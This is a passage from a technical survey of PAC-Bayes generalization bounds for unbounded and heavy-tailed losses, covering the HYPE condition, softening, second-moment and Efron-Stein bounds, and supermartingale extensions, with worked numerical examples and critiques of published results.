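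### When the variance shrinks with the excess risk

The constant left over at λ = n came from a tail term that did not depend on how good the posterior was. Wang and Yang (2026), in *PAC-Bayes Bounds for Gibbs Posteriors via Singular Learning Theory*, use a condition that removes it. Let h* be a hypothesis with the smallest possible risk, and let D(h) = R(h) − R(h*) be the excess risk of h. Their Bernstein-type condition requires, for all t between −t₀ and t₀,

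ln E_Z[exp(t(ℓ(h,Z) − ℓ(h*,Z) − D(h)))] ≤ t²L·D(h)/2.

The variance proxy L·D(h) goes to zero as h approaches the best hypothesis. With λ = ωn for a small constant ω, the tail term is (ωL/2)·D(Q), a fraction of the quantity on the left of the bound, and can move to that side. With D̂(Q) for the empirical excess risk, this gives

(1 − ωL/2)·D(Q) ≤ D̂(Q) + B/(ωn).

The complexity term now shrinks like 1/n with no constant left over.

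For squared loss, the condition holds when all predictions and the true regression function lie between −A and A and the noise is sub-Gaussian with proxy σ². The labels and the loss may still be unbounded. Wang and Yang obtain L = 32A² + 4σ², and t₀ is the smaller of 3/(16A²) and 1/(2σ²). A user can choose A by clipping predictions, if the true function also lies between −A and A, but choosing σ again requires knowledge of the noise.

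For the Gibbs posterior, their main theorem then replaces the divergence by a property of the model. With probability at least 1 − δ,

D(Q) ≤ 2/((1 − ωL/2)ωn) · (κ ln n − (m − 1) ln ln n + ln(2/δ) + C₀),

where m ≥ 1 is an integer and C₀ does not depend on n. The number κ is the real log canonical threshold, a quantity from singular learning theory, which studies models where many parameter settings give the same predictions. It measures how quickly prior probability runs out near the best hypotheses: the prior probability of an excess risk below ε falls roughly like ε^κ. In a regular model with d parameters, κ = d/2. Directions in which the parameters can move without changing the predictions make it smaller. For a ReLU neural network that is larger than it needs to be, κ is at most half the number of parameters in the smallest network that represents the true function.

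The constants are large. With A = σ = 1, L is 36, and the best choice, ω = 1/36, gives a leading factor of 144/n. For a regular model with 10 parameters and 10,000 samples, the bound on the excess risk is then 0.72 even before accounting for C₀, while the excess risk itself can never exceed 4.

In overparameterised models the remainder can be a greater obstacle. Wang and Yang apply the theorem to filling in a partly observed matrix, such as users' ratings of products, by writing it as a product of two thinner matrices. For 1,000 users, 50 products, an inner dimension of 20 and a true rank of 5, κ is 2,950, whereas half the number of parameters is 10,500. With a million ratings, κ ln n is about 41,000. But the remainder is of the order of the squared inner dimension times the sum of the matrix dimensions, which is 420,000 before a further logarithmic factor. Unless its unstated constant factor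 is small, the remainder outweighs the saving from the smaller κ at realistic sample sizes.

The theorem also bounds only the excess risk over the best available hypothesis, so it shows how fast a Gibbs posterior learns but not whether the best hypothesis is acceptable. The constant κ also depends on the unknown truth, here through the rank of the matrix.

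## Loss ranges that depend on the hypothesis

The constants in light-tail bounds describe the data, so the analyst has to assume them. The range of a loss, by contrast, sometimes follows from its formula, provided each hypothesis may have a range of its own. A linear predictor with small weights can only make moderate errors on bounded inputs, even though the errors have no limit over all linear predictors. Haddouche, Guedj and colleagues (2020), in *PAC-Bayes unleashed*, turned this observation into an assumption, the hypothesis-dependent range or HYPE condition. It requires a known function K, which does not depend on the data, such that

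0 ≤ ℓ(h,z) ≤ K(h) for every z.

K(h) is finite for each h but may be unbounded over the class. This assumption is weaker than a fixed range, but it still requires the loss of each hypothesis to be bounded, so regression with Gaussian label noise violates it. If the loss of h is a million on some outcome, then K(h) is at least a million, however improbable that outcome is.

### The theorem and its constant

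Haddouche and colleagues write λ = n^α, with α fixed in advance. As in the earlier proofs, they need an upper limit on E_S[exp(λ(R(h) − R̂(h)))] for a single h. They start from the function

f = Σᵢ (1 − ℓ(h,Zᵢ)/K(h)),

a sum of n terms between 0 and 1, for which f − E[f] = n(R(h) − R̂(h))/K(h). They then use a theorem of Boucheron, Lugosi and Massart on self-bounding functions. A function f of n independent variables is (a,b)-self-bounding if leaving out any one variable lowers it by between 0 and 1, and the n reductions add up to at most af + b. When a ≤ 1/3, the theorem gives, for s ≥ 0,

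ln E[exp(s(f − E[f]))] ≤ (aE[f] + b)s²/2.

Here, leaving out Zᵢ removes the i-th term of the sum, so the reductions add up to f itself. Since f ≤ n, we have f ≤ f/3 + 2n/3, which allows a = 1/3 and b = 2n/3. The right side is then at most ns²/2, and setting s = λK(h)/n gives

E_S[exp(λ(R(h) − R̂(h)))] ≤ exp(λ²K(h)²/(2n)) = exp(K(h)²/(2n^(1−2α))).

Change of measure and Markov's inequality finish the proof. With probability at least 1 − δ, for all Q,

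R(Q) ≤ R̂(Q) + (B + ln E_{h∼P}[exp(K(h)²/(2n^(1−2α)))])/n^α.

Self-bounding functions are unnecessary here. For a fixed h, the loss lies in an interval of length K(h), so Hoeffding's lemma gives the exponent λ²K(h)²/(8n), a quarter of the one from the self-bounding argument. The journal version, *PAC-Bayes Unleashed* (Haddouche, Guedj and colleagues, 2021), replaces that argument with Hoeffding's lemma but keeps the old constant, because it places ℓ(h,Z) − R(h) in the interval from −K(h) to K(h), which has length 2K(h). For any given h, this difference varies only over an interval of length K(h).

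Both versions also require Q and P to have the same support, which rules out a truncated Gaussian posterior under a Gaussian prior. This restriction seems unnecessary. The proof rewrites an expectation under P as one under Q, and the two are equal only if the supports are the same. If Q leaves out part of P's support, the expectation under P is larger, and the proof still works.

### Bounded losses and the choice of α

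With K(h) = C for every h, the bound becomes

R(Q) ≤ R̂(Q) + B/n^α + C²/(2n^(1−α)).

Rodríguez-Gálvez, Rivasplata and colleagues (2024), in *A note on generalization bounds for losses with finite moments*, object that HYPE bounds decrease more slowly than McAllester's when the loss is bounded. (Rivasplata co-wrote both papers.) They are right for any fixed α other than 1/2, because one of the two terms then shrinks more slowly than 1/√n. At α = 1/2 the bound matches McAllester's power of n, but it contains B where McAllester's contains √B. If the divergence grows like √n as the posterior becomes more concentrated, McAllester's bound still shrinks like n^(−1/4), while the HYPE bound at α = 1/2 does not shrink.

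Haddouche and colleagues don't want the same rate for every term. The analyst can reduce KL(Q‖P) by choosing a different posterior, they argue, but can do nothing about C², so a large C may call for α below 1/2. The best value is

α = 1/2 + ln(2B/C²)/(2 ln n),

which is another way of writing λ = √(2nB)/C. The width is then C√(2B/n), twice that of the basic bound because of the lost factor of four. With n = 10,000, B = 23 and C = 1,000, the best α is slightly negative, and it reduces the width from 5,000 at α = 1/2 to 68.

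So a well-chosen α removes most of the objection. But the experiments in both versions of the paper select α after seeing the data, without the union bound this requires. For 17 candidate values, that bound would add only ln 17 ≈ 2.8 to B.

One of these experiments is a classification problem with ten-dimensional synthetic data. The prior is Gaussian with mean zero and variance 1/2 in each coordinate, and the posterior is a Gaussian centred on a weight vector from logistic regression. Only the sign of the predictor's output affects the error, so Haddouche and colleagues rescale the fitted vector to length 1. The distance between the two centres then adds only 1 to the divergence. With the tuned α, the upper bound on the error rate is below 10 per cent. In a second experiment, they train a separate prior on each half of the data and use each prior to certify the posterior on the other half.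 This improves on the fixed prior, but they leave out the rescaling and acknowledge that the fixed prior would have done better with it.

### Averaging over the prior or over the posterior

HYPE is of interest when K varies between hypotheses, but the theorem then has a more serious weakness than its constant. Its bound can stay wide even if the posterior excludes the hypotheses with large ranges, because the average over the prior still includes them. Suppose half of the prior lies on hypotheses of range 1 and half on hypotheses of range 1,000, while the posterior uses only those of range 1. Again let n = 10,000 and B = 23. The hypotheses of range 1,000 contribute ½exp(50λ²) to the average over the prior, so its logarithm is close to 50λ² − ln 2. The best λ is then about 0.67, and the width is 66.8, compared with 67.8 if every hypothesis had a range of 1,000.

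This happens because the proof first uses change of measure to replace an average over Q with an exponential average over P, and only then bounds the exponential moment of each h. The tail term therefore no longer depends on the posterior. Putting less prior weight on the hypotheses with wide loss ranges hardly helps, because a weight q only adds ln q to the exponent. At λ = 678, the best value for hypotheses of range 1, that weight would have to be below about e^(−23,000,000) to avoid loosening the bound.

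Subtracting the tail term before the change of measure avoids this. Take

φ(h) = λ(R(h) − R̂(h)) − λ²K(h)²/(2n).

For every h, the expectation of exp φ(h) over the sample is at most 1, so its average over any prior is also at most 1. The usual proof then gives, for a λ fixed in advance and for all Q,

R(Q) ≤ R̂(Q) + B/λ + λE_{h∼Q}[K(h)²]/(2n).

In the example, E_{h∼Q}[K(h)²] is 1 and the width is 0.068, almost a thousand times smaller than 66.8. Hoeffding's constant would halve both widths. The conjugate method of Casado and colleagues also averages over the posterior, and its bound holds for all λ at once. *Efron-Stein PAC-Bayesian Inequalities* (Kuzborskij and Szepesvári, 2019) had already averaged a variance proxy over the posterior. For bounded losses, the analyst can compute this proxy from the squared training losses. A later supermartingale bound replaces K(h)² with second moments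 of the loss.

### Linear regression with absolute loss

Haddouche and colleagues work out their theorem for linear predictors h·x in d dimensions with the loss |h·x − y|. If every input satisfies ‖x‖ ≤ B₀ and every label |y| ≤ C₀, the triangle inequality gives

K(h) = B₀‖h‖ + C₀.

As with squared loss, the exponential moment has a finite average only under a narrow enough Gaussian prior. If the prior has mean zero and variance σ² in each coordinate, the condition is

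σ² < n^(1−2α)/B₀².

For a prior variance equal to a fraction t of this limit, and d ≥ 6, the theorem adds to the empirical risk

(KL(Q‖P) + ln(2/δ))/n^α + C₀²/(2(1 − t)n^(1−α)) + (d/n^α)·[ln(1 + C₀√(t/(2(1 − t)n^(1−2α)))) + ½ ln(1/(1 − t))].

The limit on the prior variance σ² is tight in the experiment. Inputs and true coefficients come from Gaussians with standard deviation 5, truncated so that every coordinate lies between −10 and 10. In ten dimensions B₀² is 1,000, so at α = 1/2 the prior variance must stay below 0.001, and in fifty dimensions it must stay below 0.0002. The true coefficients, however, have a variance of about 19 after truncation. The table gives the penalty that a posterior centred on coefficients of that size would incur for its distance from the prior, with n = 10,000 and t = 1/2 as in the paper.

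| Dimension | α | Prior variance | Divergence due to the centre | Its share of the bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1/2 | 0.0005 | 193,000 | 1,930 |
| 10 | 1/4 | 0.05 | 1,930 | 193 |
| 10 | 0 | 5 | 19 | 19 |
| 50 | 1/2 | 0.0001 | 4,840,000 | 48,400 |
| 50 | 1/4 | 0.01 | 48,400 | 4,840 |
| 50 | 0 | 1 | 484 | 484 |

In this experiment, a predictor that always returns zero has a loss of at most C₀, which is 31.6 in ten dimensions and 70.7 in fifty. Only one row of the table is below C₀. In that row λ equals 1, so the confidence term ln(2/δ) no longer shrinks as the sample size grows.

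The share in the table's last column is smaller for the actual posterior, because the experiment's target is the square root of the inner product of the input with the true coefficients. (As printed, this target is undefined for the half of all inputs whose inner product is negative.) In ten dimensions, a least-squares fit to the square root would have coefficients about a ninth as large as the true ones. The share then falls to about 23 at α = 1/2 and 2.3 at α = 1/4, so tuning α matters a lot here.

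Haddouche and colleagues plot the bound for both dimensions with the best α from a grid, and find larger errors in the higher dimension. To their knowledge, this was the first PAC-Bayes bound computed for an unbounded problem. They caution that "our bound might not be tight", because a linear predictor cannot fit a square root well and the risk may be large for any posterior. A large risk would explain a high bound but not a loose one, because looseness comes from the penalty, which the narrow prior inflates here.

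### Softening large losses

To keep the exponential moment finite under any prior, Haddouche and colleagues also propose to shrink large losses, an idea they take from the truncated risk estimates of Catoni and Holland. A softening function ψ is nondecreasing, equals x for x between 0 and 1, and never exceeds x beyond that. Examples are min(x,1), and the function that continues as 2√x − 1 above 1. Given a threshold s, the analyst replaces each loss ℓ with sψ(ℓ/s), and each range K(h) with sψ(K(h)/s). Writing R̂_s for the average softened loss on the sample, the bound becomes

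R(Q) ≤ R̂_s(Q) + E_{h∼Q}[K(h)·1{K(h) ≥ s}] + (B + ln E_{h∼P}[exp(λ²s²ψ(K(h)/s)²/(2n))])/λ.

The second term on the right bounds the part of the risk that softening removes. If K(h) is below s, softening does not change any loss of h. Otherwise, the removed part is at most K(h) times the probability of a loss of s or more, and the proof replaces that probability with 1. A hypothesis with K(h) at or above s therefore contributes its full K(h), even if it almost never has a large loss. The paper assumes that K has a finite average under every posterior. Taken literally, this would force K to be bounded, but a finite average under the posterior in use is enough.

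With ψ(x) = min(x,1), the logarithm in the last term is at most λ²s²/(2n) for any prior. In the example with two kinds of hypotheses, a threshold just above 1 reduces the width to 0.068, the same as averaging over the posterior. The two methods give different widths once the posterior puts some weight on the wide hypotheses. Every entry in the table uses B = 23 and the best λ for that entry.

| Posterior weight on range 1,000 | Average over the prior | Softened, threshold just above 1 | Average over the posterior |
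|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 66.8 | 0.068 | 0.068 |
| 1 in a million | 66.8 | 0.069 | 0.096 |
| 1 in a thousand | 66.8 | 1.07 | 2.15 |
| 1 in a hundred | 66.8 | 10.1 | 6.8 |
| 1 | 66.8 | 1,000 | 67.8 |

The softening bound grows with the range of the large-range hypotheses, while the posterior-average bound grows with the square root of their mean squared range. Softening therefore gives a better bound when these hypotheses have very little weight and a worse one when they have more. Both bounds are loose when they have a lot of weight.

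For regression, softening removes the limit on the prior variance, but the range can still make the bound wide. In ten dimensions, a predictor with coefficients as large as the true ones has K(h) ≈ 471. A threshold of 500 would give a width of about 34 even if B were only 23, still above the 31.6 guaranteed by the zero predictor. Haddouche and colleagues leave the best choice of ψ as an open problem.

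### From a random predictor to a single one

Lemire Paquin, Chaib-Draa and Giguère (2026), in *Smoothness-Based Derandomization of PAC-Bayes Bounds*, use ranges that depend on the hypothesis to certify the single predictor at the posterior mean, instead of one drawn at random from Q. Let w̄ be the mean weight vector of Q. Then

R(w̄) − R̂(w̄) = [R(Q) − R̂(Q)] + [J − Ĵ],

where J = R(w̄) − R(Q) and Ĵ = R̂(w̄) − R̂(Q). A PAC-Bayes bound controls the first bracket. J and Ĵ are averages of the Jensen gap, the difference between the loss at the mean weights and the mean loss. For a linear predictor and a loss whose slope changes gradually, this gap is at most proportional to the posterior variance σ². Lemire Paquin and colleagues bound the second bracket for all mean vectors up to a given length, using Rademacher complexity, which measures how well a class of functions can fit random signs. The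 resulting terms vanish as n grows, and the loss need not be convex.

For the first bracket, they assume that the output of each hypothesis has a known limit and that the loss changes at most in proportion to the output. This bounds the loss on both sides of its value at output zero, so Hoeffding's lemma yields the HYPE exponent without the wasted factor of four. In regression they first subtract |y| from the absolute loss and bound the average of |y| separately, which removes C₀ from the range. They then set λ = √n/(B₀σ√(d + 1)). With this choice the average over the Gaussian prior is (1 + 1/d)^(d/2), which is less than √e, and the result is

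R(Q) ≤ R̂(Q) + (B₀σ√(d + 1)/√n)(KL(Q‖P) + ln(2/δ) + ½) + C₀√(ln(2/δ)/(2n)).

Any prior variance is now allowed, because λ shrinks as σ grows. Lemire Paquin and colleagues count the factor √(d + 1) as an improvement over HYPE, whose explicit bound grows linearly with the dimension. But their factor also multiplies the divergence, while HYPE's dimension term does not. With a divergence of 20 in fifty dimensions, δ = 0.05, and labels small enough to ignore, their bound is about three times as wide as the one from the HYPE theorem with t = 1/2 and the same prior.

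The absolute loss has a kink, so the step to a single predictor requires a smooth substitute, here the Huber loss, which is quadratic for errors up to ρ and linear beyond. In the earlier ten-dimensional experiment, with fitted coefficients a ninth the size of the true ones, n = 10,000, δ = 0.05 and ρ = 1, the resulting bound adds about 17 to the training loss even with the best σ. Hoeffding's inequality adds only 0.4 for the predictor that always returns zero, which needs no training.

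Lemire Paquin and colleagues also compare their bound with a version for bounded losses. They use a bounded multi-class loss, to which both versions apply, with n = 100,000 and 50 input dimensions. The unbounded version is tighter only for very small weights and in low dimension, and they recommend the bounded version otherwise. For networks with one hidden layer, trained on the MNIST images of handwritten digits, they compute only the bounded version. At the true sample size this bound equals 1, which is trivial because an error rate can't exceed 1, so they compare it with an earlier margin bound at hypothetical sample sizes of 6 billion and 100 billion.

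## Nonnegative losses with a finite second moment

The HYPE condition requires an upper bound on the loss of each hypothesis. For a nonnegative loss, it is enough to know an upper bound M on the expected squared loss. The loss itself can then be unbounded, and its upper tail need not have a finite exponential moment.

An upper bound on the risk fails only if the sample average is too low. A very large loss in the sample raises the average, which loosens the bound without invalidating it. The bound fails when the sample misses large losses that contribute to the risk, and M, the bound on the second moment, limits that contribution. Losses above a threshold s contribute at most M/s to the risk, and a single draw exceeds s with probability at most M/s². At s = √(nM), this probability is at most 1/n, so a sample of size n can easily miss all such losses, but they contribute at most √(M/n) to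 the risk, which is 0.01 when M = 1 and n = 10,000.

### The proof

For x ≥ 0,

exp(−x) ≤ 1 − x + x²/2.

The two sides are equal at x = 0, and the right side minus the left has derivative exp(−x) − 1 + x, which is never negative. Setting x = λℓ(h,Z)/n, taking expectations and using 1 + u ≤ exp(u) gives

E_Z[exp(−λℓ(h,Z)/n)] ≤ exp(−λR(h)/n + λ²M/(2n²)).

Multiplying by exp(λR(h)/n) and raising both sides to the power n gives

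E_S[exp(λ(R(h) − R̂(h)))] ≤ exp(λ²M/(2n)).

The usual proof then yields, with probability at least 1 − δ and for all Q,

R(Q) ≤ R̂(Q) + B/λ + λM/(2n),

with width √(2MB/n) at the best λ. This is the sub-Gaussian bound with M in place of σ². The methods for choosing λ after seeing the data therefore carry over, at the same cost, since none of them used the upper tail.

Rivasplata and colleagues state this result in an appendix as a bound for a "free range" loss. They describe the calculation as well known and credit a 2016 thesis by Thiemann. Holland had already assumed a uniform limit on the second moment in *PAC-Bayes under potentially heavy tails* (2019). However, Rodríguez-Gálvez and colleagues note that his bound also needs a third moment, replaces the empirical risk with another estimate, and contains a term that may grow with n.

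For a loss in [0,C], M can be as large as C², and the second-moment bound is then twice as wide as the basic bound. But M is at most C times the largest risk in the class, so the second-moment bound is tighter whenever every risk is below C/4. With C = 1,000 and M = 1, the width in the running example (n = 10,000, B ≈ 23.0) falls from 34 to 0.068.

The loss must be nonnegative because the inequality for exp(−x) reverses when x is negative. If the loss has a known negative minimum, subtracting that minimum first makes it nonnegative. Subtracting a positive minimum can also help, because it makes M smaller.

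### Averaging the second moment over the posterior

Rivasplata and colleagues take M to be the largest second moment of the loss over all hypotheses. They say M is finite when the loss is sub-Gaussian or sub-exponential, but this holds only if the tail constants are the same for all hypotheses. In the earlier regression example with Gaussian residuals, each loss is sub-exponential, but its second moment is 3v_h², which is unbounded over all weight vectors.

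The remedy is the one that worked for hypothesis-dependent ranges: subtracting the tail term before the change of measure. With M(h) for E_Z[ℓ(h,Z)²], this gives, for all Q,

R(Q) ≤ R̂(Q) + B/λ + λE_{h∼Q}[M(h)]/(2n).

A supermartingale argument extends this bound to all sample sizes at once.

The average can be finite even when M(h) is unbounded over the class, as it is for a Gaussian posterior in the regression example. For squared loss, M(h)/R(h)² is the kurtosis of the residuals if their mean is zero. An analyst who trusts an upper limit on the kurtosis therefore doesn't have to assume that the residuals are Gaussian. The conjugate method of Casado and colleagues, with the Gaussian assumption, put the risk at no more than 1.13 times the empirical risk. Using only a kurtosis of 3, the Gaussian value, the same method gives a factor of 1.16, and a kurtosis of up to 10 gives 1.34. (As before,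 R(h) must be nearly constant over Q.)

### A loss with a Pareto tail

Suppose the loss ℓ of every hypothesis exceeds x with probability (1 + x)⁻³. This is a Pareto distribution shifted to start at zero. Its mean is 0.5 and its second moment is 1, but its third moment is infinite. The expectation of exp(tℓ) is also infinite for every t > 0, so no sub-gamma condition can hold for the upper tail. The largest of 10,000 losses is typically about 23, nearly fifty times the mean.

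With M = 1, the width of the upper limit on the risk is still 0.068, partly because the bound uses the second moment instead of the variance, which is 0.75. Since R(h) − ℓ(h,Z) never exceeds R(h), Bernstein's inequality gives a bound that uses the variance instead, plus a small term proportional to R(h), and the width becomes 0.059.

### Why a lower limit does not follow

A lower bound on the risk requires bounding E_S[exp(λ(R̂(h) − R(h)))]. The loss now has a plus sign in the exponent, so for the Pareto loss this expectation is infinite for every λ > 0.

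A better proof would not remove this obstacle. For one hypothesis chosen in advance, the sample average falls at least 0.068 below the risk with probability at most e⁻²³, about one in 10 billion. It rises at least 0.068 above the risk with probability about 3 in 100,000, because a single loss near 700 can raise the average that much. With tails of this kind, one extreme observation accounts for most large deviations of the average, which probability theorists call the big-jump phenomenon.

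The difference is much larger when the posterior depends on the data. With a trillion hypotheses, mutually independent losses of this kind and a uniform prior, a posterior with a divergence of 20 can concentrate on the fraction e⁻²⁰ of hypotheses with the highest average training losses. Every hypothesis has a risk of 0.5, but the average training loss in this fraction is about 3.0. A lower limit with a width of 0.068 would then wrongly put the risk above 2.9. If the posterior instead concentrates on the hypotheses with the lowest average training losses, the upper limit remains valid.

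A finite second moment gives a two-sided bound for a single hypothesis fixed in advance. Chebyshev's inequality limits the deviation to √(M/(nδ)), which is 0.045 at δ = 0.05. But at δ = 10⁻⁶ the limit is 10, while the one-sided width for the same hypothesis is 0.053.

### A variance term that depends on the sample

In *Efron-Stein PAC-Bayesian Inequalities*, Kuzborskij and Szepesvári obtain a two-sided bound for heavy-tailed losses by letting its width depend on the sample. Their variance term measures how much the empirical risk would change if a fresh draw Z′ₖ replaced one of the samples:

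V(h) = (1/n²) Σₖ E[(ℓ(h,Zₖ) − ℓ(h,Z′ₖ))² | Zₖ].

They call it "semi-empirical" because it depends on both the sample and the unknown distribution. For a nonnegative loss,

V(h) ≤ (1/n²)(Σₖ ℓ(h,Zₖ)² + nM(h)).

The user can compute the sum of squared training losses, but not M(h).

The proof rests on an inequality that holds for every λ, positive or negative:

E_S[exp(λ(R(h) − R̂(h)) − λ²V(h)/2)] ≤ 1.

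The bound needs no exponential moment because a large loss also increases V(h). If D is the difference between the losses on Zₖ and Z′ₖ, then D and −D are equally likely. Averaging over the two signs gives cosh(λD/n)·exp(−λ²D²/(2n²)), which is at most 1 for any D.

After the change of measure, Kuzborskij and Szepesvári average over λ with Gaussian weights instead of choosing one value. This leaves a constant y > 0 that the analyst must fix in advance. Writing V(Q) for the posterior average of V(h), the version in *PAC-Bayes Bounds for Bandit Problems* (2022) has, with probability at least 1 − δ and for all Q,

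|R(Q) − R̂(Q)| ≤ √(2(y + V(Q))(B + ½ ln(1 + V(Q)/y))).

The original theorem multiplies the last logarithm by ln(1/δ) and covers only one rule for turning samples into posteriors. The extra factor is unnecessary because Markov's inequality yields the smaller term, and the restriction to one rule is unnecessary because the change of measure holds for all Q simultaneously.

For the Pareto loss, suppose that the observed mean square is also 1. Kuzborskij and Szepesvári suggest y = 1/n² when the scale of V is unknown. With this choice, the width is 0.106, or 0.123 in the original form, compared with 0.068 for the one-sided bound. They also prove a version without y, but it contains the expectation of V over samples and posteriors, and its width here is 0.148.

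The wider interval protects against a misleadingly high average. If one of the 10,000 losses were 1,000 for every hypothesis in the posterior, the empirical risk would rise by 0.1 and the width would grow to about 0.78, so the interval would still extend far below the inflated average.

Rivasplata (2021), in *A note on a confidence bound of Kuzborskij and Szepesvári*, gives shorter proofs and stresses that independence is the only crucial assumption, so the samples need not come from the same distribution. But the bound is vacuous if M(h) is infinite, because V(h) is then infinite too, and the user can't compute the bound if M(h) is finite but unknown. An upper limit on the risk therefore requires the same information as the simpler one-sided bound. M(h) is hard to estimate from data when disasters are rare.

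For losses in [0,1], Kuzborskij and Szepesvári remove the unknown part by applying their theorem again, to the squared losses. (Their proof has a factor of 2 where the algebra gives 4.) Because the losses are bounded, the variance term of the squared losses can be controlled by that of the losses. Without a fixed range, the second application would introduce an unknown fourth moment.

In one of their applications, the user does know the second moment. An agent has recorded the rewards of actions chosen by one policy and wants to estimate the average reward of another policy. The standard method weights each reward by the ratio of the two policies' probabilities for the action taken. These weights can be extremely large, but the user knows both policies and can calculate the expected squared weight exactly. Kuzborskij and Szepesvári divide the weighted sum of rewards by the sum of the weights,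 which must not be too small. They control that sum with the one-sided inequality for nonnegative variables: with probability at least 1 − δ, the sum of n independent weights W₁, …, Wₙ is at least

nE[W₁] − √(2n ln(1/δ)E[W₁²]).

### Losses with infinite variance

The second moment can be replaced by a weaker one. For 1 < p ≤ 2 and x ≥ 0,

exp(−x) ≤ 1 − x + xᵖ/p.

Aminian (2026), in *Generalization Bounds Under Heavy-Tailed Losses*, derives PAC-Bayes bounds and other guarantees under a moment assumption of this order. If E_Z[ℓ(h,Z)ᵖ] ≤ M_p for every h, putting the inequality through the proof above gives, at the best λ, a width of

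M_p^{1/p}·(pB/((p − 1)n))^{(p−1)/p}.

For p = 2 this is √(2MB/n) again. For smaller p the bound shrinks more slowly with n. Halving the width takes four times as many samples at p = 2, eight times as many at p = 1.5, and 2,048 times as many at p = 1.1.

The table shows both widths for losses that exceed x with probability (1 + x)⁻ᵃ, again with n = 10,000 and B ≈ 23.0. The third column gives the median of the largest loss in the sample.

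| Tail index a | Risk | Largest of 10,000 losses | Second moment | Width with p = 2 | Width with p = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.50 | 23 | 1 | 0.068 | 0.134 |
| 2.5 | 0.67 | 45 | 2.7 | 0.111 | 0.190 |
| 2.1 | 0.91 | 95 | 18 | 0.289 | 0.291 |
| 2.01 | 0.99 | 116 | 198 | 0.954 | 0.332 |
| 2 | 1.00 | 119 | infinite | none | 0.337 |
| 1.8 | 1.25 | 203 | infinite | none | 0.501 |

As a approaches 2, the second moment goes to infinity although the losses hardly change. Near a = 2, the bound with p = 1.5 is tighter even though the variance is still finite. An analyst who wants the tighter bound must either choose p in advance or split δ between the two.

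Eshima, Esposito and Paudice (2026), in *A One-Sided McDiarmid-Type Inequality for Heavy Tails via Reverse KL Tensorization*, extended this kind of result from averages to other functions of independent samples. McDiarmid's classical inequality requires that changing one sample can alter the function only by a fixed amount. Eshima and colleagues look instead at the gap between the function's value and the highest value it could reach if only sample k changed. With the other samples held fixed, each gap has a p-th moment, and V_p is an upper limit on the sum of these n moments that must hold for all values of the other samples. If V_p is finite for some p in (1,2], then with probability at least 1 − δ,

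f(S) − E[f(S)] ≤ V_p^{1/p}·((p/(p − 1)) ln(1/δ))^{(p−1)/p}.

The function must be bounded above, but its lower tail may be heavy enough to make its variance infinite. The bound depends on the square root of ln(1/δ) at p = 2 and on its cube root at p = 1.5. Earlier inequalities that allowed infinite variance without requiring the function to have an upper bound had tail probabilities that fell only polynomially.

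Eshima and colleagues apply the theorem to the largest value of R(h) − R̂(h) over a whole class of hypotheses. This is not an average of independent terms, so the simpler argument doesn't cover it. But increasing one loss can only lower it, and the gap for sample k is at most ℓ(h′,Zₖ)/n, where h′ is a hypothesis determined by the other samples. (If no hypothesis attains the maximum, one can come arbitrarily close.) Since h′ does not depend on Zₖ, the p-th moment of this gap is at most M_p/nᵖ. With probability at least 1 − δ, for all h in a countable class,

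R(h) ≤ R̂(h) + 2ℜₙ + M_p^{1/p}·((p/(p − 1)) ln(1/δ)/n)^{(p−1)/p}.

This is a uniform bound, not a PAC-Bayes bound. It replaces the KL divergence with ℜₙ, the Rademacher complexity of the class of losses. It needs no prior, and it covers each single hypothesis as well as the average over any Q. But the penalty is the same for every hypothesis, and a finite M_p does not ensure that ℜₙ is finite or shrinks with n. For M = 1, p = 2 and δ = 0.05, the last term is 0.024. A PAC-Bayes bound with a divergence of 20 has a width of 0.068, so the uniform bound is tighter only if ℜₙ is below about 0.022.

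## Supermartingale bounds for growing and dependent samples

The bounds so far hold for independent samples of a single size, fixed in advance. Analysts often recompute a limit as data arrive and stop once it is low enough. This invalidates the guarantee, because each sample size has its own set of samples on which the bound fails. For a single rule whose bounded loss has nonzero variance, the law of the iterated logarithm implies that Hoeffding's limit, recomputed after every observation, will eventually fall below the true risk with probability 1.

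Rodríguez-Gálvez and colleagues note that a union bound over sample sizes makes any PAC-Bayes bound hold for all sample sizes simultaneously, and that this loosens the bound only slightly if it depends on δ only through ln(1/δ). For example, giving sample size n a failure probability of δ/(n(n + 1)) adds ln(n(n + 1)) to B. In the running example with σ = 1, this adds 18.4 and raises the width from 0.068 to 0.091. Supermartingales usually loosen the bound less, and they also allow dependent data.

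### Ville's inequality

A gambler starts with 1 euro and bets on tosses of a fair coin. He can stake any part of his wealth on each toss, and his stakes may depend on earlier tosses. His expected wealth after the next toss equals his present wealth, so his wealth is a martingale. If the casino keeps part of every win, his expected wealth after the next toss is at most his present wealth, so his wealth is a supermartingale.

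By Markov's inequality, he has at most a 1 in 20 chance of holding 20 euros or more after the hundredth toss. Jean Ville showed in 1939 that the same limit applies to his chance of ever holding 20 euros, even in an endless game. For any nonnegative supermartingale N₀, N₁, … with E[N₀] ≤ 1,

P(Nₙ ≥ 1/δ for some n) ≤ δ.

To prove this, suppose the gambler stops betting as soon as his wealth reaches 1/δ. His wealth is still a supermartingale, so its expectation after n tosses is at most 1. If he has reached the target by then, he still holds at least 1/δ, which by Markov's inequality happens with probability at most δ. This bound is the same for every n, so it also holds for the probability that he ever reaches the target. No smaller bound holds in general, because a gambler who always stakes everything on a fair coin reaches 16 euros with probability exactly 1/16.

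### Replacing Markov's inequality

The exponential moment in a PAC-Bayes proof behaves like a gambler's wealth. Let t be the weight on each observation, which earlier sections wrote as λ/n, and keep it fixed as n grows. For a sub-Gaussian loss with variance proxy σ², define

Nₙ(h) = exp(Σᵢ [t(R(h) − ℓ(h,Zᵢ)) − t²σ²/2]), with i running from 1 to n.

Every new observation multiplies Nₙ(h) by a factor whose expectation is at most 1, so Nₙ(h) is a supermartingale that starts at 1. Its average over the prior P is also a supermartingale if P was fixed before the data were seen. An analyst who chose P afterwards could put all of its mass on the hypothesis with the largest Nₙ(h), and the average could then have an expectation above 1.

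Change of measure then works as before, and Ville's inequality takes the place of Markov's. With probability at least 1 − δ, for all n and all Q at once,

R(Q) ≤ R̂(Q) + B/(tn) + tσ²/2.

This is the earlier sub-Gaussian bound with λ = tn. Choosing t for n = 10,000 gives the same width of 0.068 at that sample size, and the bound is now also valid at every other sample size. The posterior may change as data arrive, and the analyst may stop at any time, for any reason.

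### The Bercu–Touati process

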